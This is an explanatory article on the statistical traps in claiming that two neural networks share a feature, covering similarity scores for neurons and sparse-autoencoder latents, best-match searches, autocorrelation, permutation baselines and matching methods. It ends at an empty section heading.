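# Statistical traps in claiming that two neural networks share the same feature

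## What it means for two networks to share a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of the work describes one network at a time. For example, a researcher might find a neuron that is active on French text. A bolder claim is that something in one network also exists in another, such as a larger model from a different company or a network that differs only in its seed, the random starting point of training. Such claims matter for AI safety because a finding about one model is much less useful if researchers must start again with the next. Whether a claim is true depends first on what "the same feature" means, and the phrase has at least five senses.

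### Neurons, directions and latents

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Running n inputs through the network and recording one layer's d activations for each gives a table with n rows and d columns, called the representation matrix. Each row holds the layer's activations for one input, and each column holds one neuron's activations across all inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) bases its survey of similarity measures on pairs of these matrices, both made from the same inputs in the same order.

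One can also picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with d axes, one per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of neurons, and projecting the point onto it gives the strength of that mix as a single number. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. The axes are special in some layers but not in others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain that in the feed-forward blocks of a transformer, the architecture of most language models, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so singles out the axes. In the residual stream, the running sum that every block reads from and adds to, nothing singles them out, and a feature may lie along any direction.

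Papers often use "feature" both for what a network represents and for the part of the network that represents it. Here, a feature is a property of the input or the behaviour, such as "this text is French", and a unit is the neuron or comparable element that a researcher believes represents it.

Neurons and features seldom match one to one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper explains such "polysemantic" neurons by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes little interference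 as long as the features rarely occur together. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough of them to give every feature its own. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons make it unreliable to compare networks neuron by neuron. If one network mixes cats with cars and another mixes cats with boats, both represent cats, but no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

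A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer to separate the mixture. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results, and training pushes the sum towards the original vector. Each entry in the list is a latent, which consists of a direction and a rule for when and how strongly it is active. Many latents are easier to describe than neurons are. But two SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn only some of the same latents, so a latent, like a neuron, may not correspond to a feature.

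### From convergent learning to universality

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNet-style image classifiers that differed only in random seed. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether they also worked the same way internally. For every unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it best. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. They took the low correlations to mean that one network had learned features that the other had not, at least not in a single unit. They also suspected that two networks might represent the same thing with different numbers of units. For example, one network might cover the variation among human faces with six units and another with five, which leaves the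 sixth without a partner even though both networks represent faces. They concluded that the networks shared small groups of dimensions, but that the particular units spanning those dimensions differed.

Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that two kinds of low-level detector, one for curves and one for boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also recognized that correlation would not be enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies are active on many of the same photographs but are importantly different features.

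If universality held in its strongest form, they argued, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each separately. The evidence since then falls between these two cases. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found close counterparts across random seeds for only 1–5% of neurons. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which the same algorithms recur, from strong universality, in which the internal representations also converge. They find support for the weak form and call the evidence for the strong form fragile. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists whether conclusions transfer between model families as an open question.

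Alignment researchers have practical reasons to want to know whether two networks share a feature. Take probes, small classifiers that read a concept such as "this request is harmful" from a model's activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so developers would like to keep using it when they replace the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) aims for a frozen probe that stays predictive on a new model without new labels or retraining. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested a version of this idea on six language models from four families, using 600 neutral sentences to rotate one model's activation space onto another's. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. On three tasks about properties of the prompt,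 the best type of probe kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance score of a probe trained on the target model itself. Results were worse for sycophancy, where the probe must predict whether the model will change its answer to suit the user, and one common type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of the reason is that sycophancy depends on the model, unlike the harmfulness of a request, and these models often gave way on different prompts.

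Researchers can also reuse explanations of shared features across models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses trained adapters to connect several language models to a single SAE. Latent 19604 in that SAE responds to cardinal numbers in every model shown, so a researcher needs to describe it only once. The sharing is only partial, though. The reported overlap scores (latents active in both models divided by latents active in either) are roughly 0.6, which implies that two models share about 24 of their 32 active latents on the same input.

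The stakes are even higher in audits, where a team that has traced a dangerous behaviour to a mechanism in one model will want to draw conclusions about its successor, which it may not have time to examine as closely. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that whether this is justified depends on which aspect of the mechanism one expects to find again: its function, its position in the network, when it appears in training, its relations to other components, or its place in weight space. He tested timing and position on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, looking for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Across nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models, these heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, while their position in the network varied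 considerably more. Even between such similar models, the time at which a head appeared was easier to predict than its layer.

### Five senses of "the same feature"

In the most common sense, two networks share a feature if a unit in one is *active on the same inputs* as a unit in the other. This is easy to check between networks of different sizes and designs, since it requires only that both receive the same data. Language models, however, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) in different ways. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared only models that split text identically, so that every activation in one had an exact counterpart in the other.

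Two units may also *point the same way*, which is meaningful only if they share a space. As Lan and colleagues note, each model learns its own basis, so the third axis of one model has nothing to do with the third axis of another, and the angle between directions in two models is meaningless without a map between their spaces. Two SAEs on the same layer of the same model share a space, so researchers can compare their directions directly, and nearly all decoder comparisons are of this kind.

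Two units can also share a feature in the sense that they *have the same effect on the output*. Researchers test this by removing each unit, running the rest of its network, and checking whether the predictions change in the same way. Of the five senses, this is the closest to what an auditor cares about, and it takes the most work to check.

A weaker requirement is that two networks *carry the same information*, so that one network's activity can be reconstructed from the other's. The neuroscientist Alex Williams, in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, warns against confusing this with similarity of form. Prediction can work in only one direction. If one layer records the exact year of an event and another records only the century, the first can be used to predict the second, but not the reverse.

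The last sense concerns whole layers. Two layers are *similarly arranged* if inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Measuring this requires deciding which differences to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates, including reordering the neurons, rotating the space and stretching it, and a score such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds in one such choice. Lan and colleagues apply the idea to latents. They pair latents that are active on the same tokens, then test whether the pairs have similar relations to one another in both models. For example, latents for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. A high score applies to the pairs as a group and does not show that any particular pair matches.

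Similar behavior does not show that two networks share a feature. Klabunde and colleagues stress that networks can produce the same outputs from dissimilar representations, and different outputs from representations that look similar. Gurnee and colleagues add that two transformers may both sort strings correctly but use different algorithms.

### Three scores for a pair of latents

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions for three of these senses, for two SAEs on the same layer of one model. Let a latent of one SAE have direction u and activation f(x) on input x, and a latent of the other have direction v and activation g(x). Both directions have length 1, and E stands for the average over inputs.

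*Decoder similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the directions:

u · v

It is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

*Activation similarity* compares when, and how strongly, the latents are active:

E[f g] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

SAE activations are never negative, so this measure runs from 0, for latents that are never active together, to 1, for latents whose activations are proportional on every input.

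*Causal similarity* compares what happens when each latent is missing. Let a(x) be the layer's activation vector and F the rest of the network, up to the output. Removing the first latent changes the output by

p(x) = F(a(x) − f(x)u) − F(a(x))

and removing the second changes it by q(x), with g and v in place of f and u. The score is

E[p · q] / √(E[‖p‖²] E[‖q‖²])

which is again a cosine, this time between two patterns of change in the output.

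Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other, so a high score on one does not imply a high score on the other. For example, suppose a layer varies along a single direction, and four inputs produce strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4. One latent activates on weak signals, with activations 1, 2, 0, 0, and another activates on strong signals, with activations 0, 0, 3, 4. Both use the same direction, and together they reproduce the layer exactly. If two SAEs both contain this pair, the weak-signal latent of one and the strong-signal latent of the other have a decoder similarity of 1 but an activation similarity of 0, because at least one of the two activations is zero on every input.

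If the layer varies along two perpendicular directions, always by the same amount in each, and each direction has its own latent, the two latents are active on the same inputs to the same degree. Their activation similarity is therefore 1, but their decoder similarity is 0 because the directions are perpendicular.

In practice, one SAE can have a single latent for a feature while a second SAE splits the feature among several latents, each for its own set of contexts. The first case is an extreme form of this, in which all the latents have the same direction. If one of the several latents (a child) accounts for a quarter of the energy, or mean squared activation, of the single latent (the parent), their activation similarity is only 0.5, although their decoder cosine is 1.

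Causal similarity is partly tied to the other two. If F is linear, it equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after F has acted on them. Latents that are never active together therefore score zero, however well their directions agree. F can also change the angle between directions drastically. If two directions u and v share a large component and differ only in the sign of a second component a tenth as large, their decoder cosine is 0.98. But if the later layers respond only to the small component, the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works when the removed contribution is small, but even in real networks a high decoder cosine does not rule out opposite effects.

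### Correlation, null hypotheses and permutation tests

Most work on neurons measures shared activity by *correlation*. To compute it, we subtract each unit's average from its activations, multiply the two results for each input, take the mean of the products, and divide by both standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the units rise and fall in strict proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in strict proportion as the other rises. Li and colleagues chose it because it does not depend on the scale of either unit. Activation similarity, as defined above, omits the subtraction, which makes a large difference for units that are rarely silent. For example, two independent units that each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0 but an activation similarity of 0.8.

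How high a score must be to count as evidence depends on what scores chance would produce. The *null hypothesis* is the statement researchers try to reject, here usually that two units are unrelated. The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. It is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. At that cut-off, about one in twenty unrelated pairs will pass as a match, and each such match is a *false positive*.

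A *permutation test* estimates the p-value by recomputing the score on shuffled data. After computing the score for two units, researchers shuffle the inputs of one, so that its response to one sentence is paired with the other unit's response to an unrelated sentence, and compute the score again. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what scores arise when any real connection is broken. The p-value is approximately the share of these scores that are at least as high as the original. Lan and colleagues instead shuffle which latent is paired with which, so they test a different null hypothesis, that their similarity score would be as high for latents paired at random.

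Rejecting a null hypothesis rules out one explanation but not the others. In *Rift* (2026), probes for deception trained on one model family and tested on another reached an average AUROC of 0.933, and each of the six transfers was significant at p < 0.001 in a test with 5,000 shuffles. The test ruled out chance but not prompt length as an explanation. When the comparison held length fixed, transfer between families was more fragile, and the result for one model, Phi-3, was unresolved.

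## Searching millions of pairs for the best match

The tests described so far apply to a single pair of units chosen in advance. Researchers rarely know which unit of a second network might correspond to a given unit of the first, so they score every possible partner and keep the one with the highest score. The highest of many scores can be large even when all the partners are unrelated to the given unit. How large depends on the number of candidates, the amount of independent data and how often the units are active.

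### The GPT-2 neuron study

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues ran such a search on GPT-2 medium, a language model with 24 layers of 4,096 feed-forward neurons, or 98,304 in total. They took five versions that differed only in seed and correlated every neuron of one with every neuron of each of the other four, about 9.7 billion pairs for each of the four, over 100 million tokens of text. Storing the activations would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept only running totals, from which the correlations can be computed at the end. These were the sum and sum of squares for each neuron and the sum of products for each pair.

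They then gave each neuron i an *excess correlation*:

ϱ(i) = average over the four other versions of [ max r(i, j) − max r̄(i, j) ]

The first term is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron j of the other version. The second is its highest correlation after a random rotation has mixed the neurons within each layer. This baseline is used to check whether single neurons match better than arbitrary mixtures do. Both terms are maximums over the same number of scores, so subtracting the second also removes some of the inflation from searching.

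Gurnee and colleagues found that 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or 1.27% of the total (printed as 1.23% in the paper), had an excess correlation above 0.5. They claimed no principled basis for this cut-off. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small.

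Neurons that matched in one version usually matched in all of them. Among those above the cut-off, the highest and lowest of a neuron's four best correlations differed by only 0.105 on average. Many were easy to describe. Some were active on a single word, and others on places in Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter and to tokens beginning with it.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 was 4.74% after 100,000 training steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint also passed at a later one. These percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues scored each pair of models separately, whereas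 Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four. For example, a neuron with excess correlations of 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 passes in one of four comparisons under the newer rule and fails under the older one.

Nandan and colleagues also found that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result means that GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. Comparing equally large groups of neurons would be more informative.

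### The best match expected by chance

Suppose a neuron has no counterpart in the other network, so that all m of its correlations there are noise. With n independent observations, each correlation is roughly normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The probability that a given one reaches t is then at most about exp(−nt²/2). The probability that at least one of them reaches t cannot exceed the sum of the m separate probabilities:

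P(highest ≥ t) ≤ m · exp(−nt²/2)

The right-hand side equals 1 when

t = √(2 ln m / n)

and falls quickly above that point. With 98,304 candidates, the probability of a chance match 20% above this level is less than 1%. The average best match is also no higher than about √(2 ln m / n). The argument does not require the m correlations to be independent of one another, which matters because neurons in the same network are often related.

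| Independent observations | Best chance match for one neuron (98,304 candidates) | Best chance match in the whole search (9.7 billion pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 5 million | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 100 million | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

The chance level depends much more on the number of observations than on the number of candidates, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from one neuron's candidates to all 9.7 billion pairs raises the chance level by only a factor of √2.

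The same problem arises in genetics, where researchers often have many measurements of few people. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) discusses a dataset with the activity of 47,292 gene probes in 90 people. By the formula above, the best of 47,292 unrelated probes could correlate with any given measurement at about 0.49. The paper also derives how large the best correlation can get by chance when researchers combine several variables. For independent variables and a large sample, n times the square of the best correlation behaves like the sum of the s largest of m squared normal variables, where s is the number of variables combined. With 1,000 observations, the best combination of five unrelated neurons out of 98,304 would therefore correlate with a target neuron at about 0.3, twice the level for a single neuron. Anyone who explains a missing match by saying that the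 other network spreads the feature over several neurons has to show a correlation above this higher chance level.

With 100 million observations, by contrast, ordinary noise cannot produce correlations anywhere near 0.5. But the formula assumes that the observations are independent and that the units are active often enough for the normal approximation to work, and either assumption can fail for language models.

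### Why a million tokens are not a million observations

Neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence and document. A neuron that responds to medical text will be active on most tokens of a medical abstract, so the hundredth token adds little information beyond the first ten. *Autocorrelation* measures this dependence as the correlation between a unit's activation on one token and its activation k tokens later.

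Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review several formulas for the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. One of them, for two unrelated series, is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) · a(k) · b(k))

where a(k) and b(k) are the autocorrelations of the two units at distance k, and the sum runs over all distances from 1 to n − 1. Because the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, nothing is lost if only one of the units is autocorrelated. If both are, the loss can be severe. Suppose each unit's autocorrelation is 0.9 at a distance of one token, 0.81 at two, and so on. Then about 9.5 tokens are worth one independent observation. If the autocorrelation starts at 0.99 instead, it takes about 100 tokens.

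Afyouni and colleagues show the effect in brain scans. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with 114 regions in a different person's brain, recorded while both were at rest. Since the two recordings were unrelated, about 6 regions should have passed a test at the 5% level by chance. Instead, 40 passed a test that ignored autocorrelation, while 3 passed their corrected test, which uses a more general formula.

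*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a simple way to apply such a correction. The method estimates the variance of the correlation from the two units' autocovariances, then runs an ordinary t test with n replaced by an effective sample size, which is 1 plus the reciprocal of that variance. It assumes that the statistical properties of each series stay constant throughout, which is doubtful for a collection of unrelated documents.

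Gurnee and colleagues split the text in their GPT-2 study into contexts of 512 tokens. In a rough worst case, where two neurons were constant within each context, 100 million tokens would amount to about 195,000 observations, and the best chance match for a neuron would be about 0.01. So dependence between tokens does not explain the 1,253 matches either. A sample of 100,000 tokens, however, would contain only about 195 contexts, and the best chance match would be about 0.34.

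### Coincidences between rare units

Many SAE latents are active on very few tokens, and for these even independent tokens do not help much. Suppose we run two SAEs with 32,000 latents each on 100,000 tokens, and every latent is active on exactly 3 tokens, chosen at random, always with the same strength. The latents in one SAE are unrelated to those in the other.

There are 32,000 × 32,000 pairs, or about 1.02 billion. The probability that two latents share exactly one token is about 3 × 3 / 100,000, or 9 in 100,000, so about 92,000 pairs share one token and have a correlation of about 0.33. The probability that they share exactly two is about 1.8 in a billion, so about two pairs do, with a correlation of 0.67. The normal approximation, applied to a billion pairs and 100,000 observations, gives a maximum correlation of only 0.02.

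The problem is worse for a best-match search, because each latent shares a token with an average of 2.9 latents on the other side. About 94% of latents therefore have a best-match correlation of at least 0.33 by coincidence. If each latent were active on only one token, about 10,000 pairs would have a correlation of exactly 1.

The normal approximation fails here because both latents are silent on nearly all of the 100,000 tokens. Shared silence is weak evidence that two rare latents match, so the number of active tokens is what counts. If each latent were active on 100 random tokens instead of 3, the best of the billion pairs would reach a correlation of only about 0.06. Real activations also vary in strength, and this can make the problem worse because a single very large activation can dominate the correlation even for a latent that is active fairly often.

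This concern applies to the GPT-2 study too, because the neurons that passed its cut-off were typically rarely active, with negative values most of the time and very positive ones occasionally. But its sample was large enough that even a neuron active on one token in 100,000 would have been active about 1,000 times, and random overlap between such neurons would produce correlations of less than 0.01. A search over the same neurons with only 100,000 tokens would not have this protection against chance matches. Before trusting a match between rare units, one should therefore check how many tokens it rests on and how many different documents they come from.

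### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The simplest correction, *Bonferroni's*, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the probability of even one false positive below 5% among 98,304 candidates, each p-value must be below 0.05/98,304, or about 5 in 10 million. For all 9.7 billion pairs, it must be below about 5 in a trillion. The guarantee comes from adding up probabilities, as in the derivation above, so it holds however the tests depend on each other. Suvorikova and colleagues applied this correction to 120 tests of whether the proportion of latents that corresponded to their counterparts differed between stories about animals and stories about families. They rejected equal proportions in 91 tests.

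Bonferroni's correction works badly with ordinary permutation tests. A test with K shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/(K + 1), so to get below 5 in a trillion, researchers would need about 190 billion shuffles for every pair. The correction may also be stricter than they need, since researchers compiling a list of a thousand shared neurons may not mind a few wrong entries.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is designed for that case. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported matches, to a chosen level q. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and reports the first k pairs. For example, suppose ten pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and five values above 0.2. With q = 0.05, the limits kq/m are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and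 so on, so the first four pairs pass. Bonferroni's correction, with a limit of 0.005 for every pair, would keep only two. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence, but not for every form of dependence.

Both procedures need valid p-values for individual pairs, which are hard to get for rare or autocorrelated units. The *maximum-statistic permutation test* avoids this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, set it out for searches over pairs of layers, and the same steps work for units:

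1. Run the search and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, using the same shuffle for all its units, so that the relations among those units stay intact.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record the highest score again.
4. Do this K times. If b of the shuffled searches have a highest score at least as high as the original, the p-value is (1 + b)/(K + 1).

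The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is also a cut-off for individual pairs, and the chance that at least one unrelated pair exceeds it is about 5%. A few hundred shuffles are enough however many pairs there are, because the test compares the observed maximum only with the shuffled maxima. Gröger and colleagues used 200.

In the example with 32,000 rare latents, most shuffled searches would find a pair with a correlation of 0.67. The cut-off would therefore be 0.67, and none of the 92,000 pairs at 0.33 would pass. But a single cut-off for all units is too strict for the common ones. A latent active on hundreds of tokens would also have to exceed 0.67, though chance could hardly produce a correlation above 0.06 for it. It is better to run the test separately for groups of units that are active about equally often.

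The shuffle must also preserve the dependence between tokens. Shuffling individual tokens destroys their autocorrelation, which makes the shuffled maxima too low. Gröger and colleagues note that clustered samples require restricted permutations that preserve the clusters. For text, this means keeping the tokens within each document in order and changing only how one network's documents are paired with the other's.

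### Re-measuring matches on new data

Even a real match can have an inflated score. Every measured correlation is the true correlation plus an error, and picking the highest favours pairs with positive errors. Suppose ten candidates all have a true correlation of 0.5 with some neuron, and their errors are independent. With 100 independent observations, the highest-scoring candidate will have a measured correlation of about 0.62 on average. Its correlation on new data will average 0.5. If none of the candidates is a real match, the highest score will fall to around zero on new data.

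The remedy is to choose the pairs on one set of data and score them on another. This also reduces the number of tests, because once a search over 9.7 billion pairs has picked one partner for each neuron, only 98,304 pairs remain to be tested on the new data. The two sets must not share documents, or the same unusual passage could produce a coincidence in one and confirm it in the other. Nandan and colleagues used a single set of 5 million tokens, so the persistence of universal neurons between checkpoints is weaker evidence than a match on a new sample would be. A coincidence on that text could recur at the next checkpoint if the two neurons had changed little.

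*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared SAEs trained on image models. After scoring a first sample of latents, the study drew a second, non-overlapping sample of 128 from each SAE and scored their matches on new images without changing any rules. It used new images because the earlier matches could have been lucky on the old ones, and new latents because researchers may have adjusted their rules until the first sample gave good results.

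Even on new data, a score needs an error margin, and the usual way to get one is the *bootstrap*. For text, this means randomly drawing as many whole documents as the sample contains, with replacement, and recomputing the score. The spread of the results over many repetitions shows how much the score depends on which documents were in the sample. Drawing single tokens would treat tokens from the same document as independent and make the margin too narrow. Suvorikova and colleagues resampled whole documents and used the same draw for all pairs of SAEs, since an unusual document affects every comparison. In simulations where they knew the true values, their 95% intervals contained those values 94.5% to 95.5% of the time.

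Resampling cannot make up for documents that are missing from the sample. In a separate simulation where rare documents had a large effect, the intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that this can happen no matter how many times one resamples. If a latent is strongly active only in a fraction p of documents, a sample of N documents includes none of those documents with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 in 1,000 and N is 768, the sample size they used for each topic in their main experiment, this probability is 46%.

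Resampling documents also doesn't show how much the result would change with different seeds. In that experiment, the researchers estimated how much more five small SAEs disagreed with one another on stories about families than on stories about animals. The standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. A claim about what networks of a certain kind generally share therefore needs more trained networks as well as more text.

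### Best matches and one-to-one assignment

The search described so far pairs each unit with its best match, even if other units have the same match. This works for testing whether a unit has a counterpart at all, but it can make two networks look more alike than they are. If one network has ten neurons for a feature and the other has one, all ten can match that one. A search in the other direction would pair the one neuron with only one of the ten, so the result can depend on which network the search starts from. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among their 1,253 universal neurons, including 105 that responded to the token marking the beginning of a text, so the neurons represent fewer than 1,253 distinct features.

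A *one-to-one assignment* allows each unit to be used only once. There are several ways to construct one, and they can give different answers. Suppose units a1 and a2 of one network have these correlations with units b1 and b2 of another:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A best-match search pairs both a1 and a2 with b1, for an average of 0.85, and leaves b2 unused. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares SAE latents across language models, uses a greedy one-to-one rule that repeatedly takes the best pair still available. Here it would pair a1 with b1, then a2 with b2, for an average of 0.5. The *Hungarian method* finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total, which pairs a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, for an average of 0.8. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match,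 which here would pair a1 with b1 and leave a2 and b2 unmatched.

The Hungarian method suits questions about whole dictionaries, because it pairs every unit on both sides when the two are equally large. It is less suited to questions about a single unit. In the example, it separates a1 from its best match, b1, only because a2 has no good alternative, so the result doesn't show that a1 and b1 are different. The method also pairs units that have no real counterpart, so researchers still need to decide which matches to believe. And it is slow for large dictionaries, since its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units.

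How much the choice matters depends on what one reports. For the small SAEs of Suvorikova and colleagues, the average activation similarity on family stories was 0.625 with best matches and 0.570 with the Hungarian method, and the average decoder cosine fell from 0.435 to 0.408. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the two methods produced nearly identical sets of matched latents, with an overlap score of 0.978 out of 1. The results probably differ because strong matches seldom compete for the same partner, so the choice mainly affects weak pairs, which lower an average but do not count as matches.

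One-to-one assignment still needs a baseline that repeats the search, because the method looks for the best match among a huge number of possible pairings. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built such a baseline in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* for three models that process video, audio and text. From each model's SAE, they selected between 184 and 190 latents that tracked brain activity in people watching a television series, and they matched the latents between models with the Hungarian method over 13,383 time points. For the baseline, they shifted one model's activations in time, moved the part that ran off the end back to the beginning, and solved the matching again. This keeps nearly all the autocorrelation but breaks the alignment between the models.

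The average correlation of the matched latents was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models. None of the shifts produced an average above about 0.04, which gives a p-value of 1 in 12,045, the lowest possible with that number of shifts. Neither autocorrelation nor the search can explain such a gap. But the researchers had selected the latents in every model for tracking the same brain recordings, and two signals that track a third tend to correlate with each other. Shifting the activations in time removes this correlation along with any other, so the test cannot measure how much of the matched latents' correlation comes from the selection.

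## Choosing what the match is compared with

Shuffling breaks every relationship between two networks, so a score that beats a shuffled baseline shows only that the networks are related in some way. Other baselines preserve some of these relationships, so a match that beats one of them must come from something other than the relationships it preserves. The right baseline depends on which explanation the study needs to rule out.

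### Why shuffled inputs are a weak test

The null hypothesis of a shuffle test is that two units have no relation at all. This is almost never true when two networks read the same text, because many units in any language model respond in some way to punctuation, common words and the beginnings of texts. Given enough tokens, even a faint relation of this kind becomes statistically significant.

Two kinds of universal neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 show how this happens. One neuron is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and others vary with a token's position in the context. Suppose a unit in one network is active on every token after a comma, and a unit in another is active on the words "and", "but" and "which". If 5% of tokens follow a comma, 4% are one of the three words, and half of those words follow a comma, the correlation between the units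 is 0.42. With 100,000 independent tokens, correlations between unrelated units have a standard deviation of only 0.003, so a shuffle test would give its lowest possible p-value even though one unit tracks punctuation and the other a class of words.

Position can have the same effect. If two units each have a correlation of 0.7 with position and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The *partial correlation* removes the linear effect of a third variable z from the correlation between f and g:

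r(f, g | z) = (r(f, g) − r(f, z) · r(g, z)) / √((1 − r(f, z)²)(1 − r(g, z)²))

Researchers can also restrict the shuffle to exchange activations only between tokens at the same position. Position then affects the shuffled data as much as the real data, so a match has to exceed the correlation that position produces. Shuffling whole contexts does this automatically if they are equally long and the tokens within each stay in order. It doesn't control for correlation produced by commas, because they fall in different places in different contexts.

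Such adjustments can also remove real matches. If two units both detect commas and nothing else, controlling for commas removes the correlation between them. So researchers have to decide beforehand whether responding to commas is the feature they are looking for or an explanation they want to exclude.

### The mimic effect

Shared causes also affect comparisons of whole layers. Neuroscientists use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) to compare brains with each other and with neural networks. RSA measures the distance between a system's responses to every pair of inputs, then correlates one system's distances with the other's. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a "mimic effect", in which two systems get a high score although they respond to different properties of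 the inputs. This happens when inputs that are alike in one property are also alike in the other. For example, glossy balloons and light bulbs resemble each other in both shape and shine, and dogs resemble neither. A system that registers only shape and one that registers only shine can therefore produce the same pattern of distances among the three.

To produce the effect deliberately, the researchers trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs from ten categories and others on copies in which the location of a single altered pixel indicated the category. In one set of copies, they placed the pixels so that categories far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels far apart. The network trained on this set classified images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance level without it, while the ordinary network ignored the pixel. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between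 the two was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel locations were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances.

The researchers then did the same with recordings from macaque visual cortex. Networks that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the recordings as well as networks trained on ordinary images.

Shuffling the images would not have exposed the problem, because the two arrangements really were related. The problem became clear when the scores fell on images without the pixel. Dujmović and colleagues argue that similar confounds arise even when nobody adds pixels, because ordinary categories come in groups. Dogs and cats, for example, are likely to be closer to each other than to aeroplanes and ships in shape, colour and texture.

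### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

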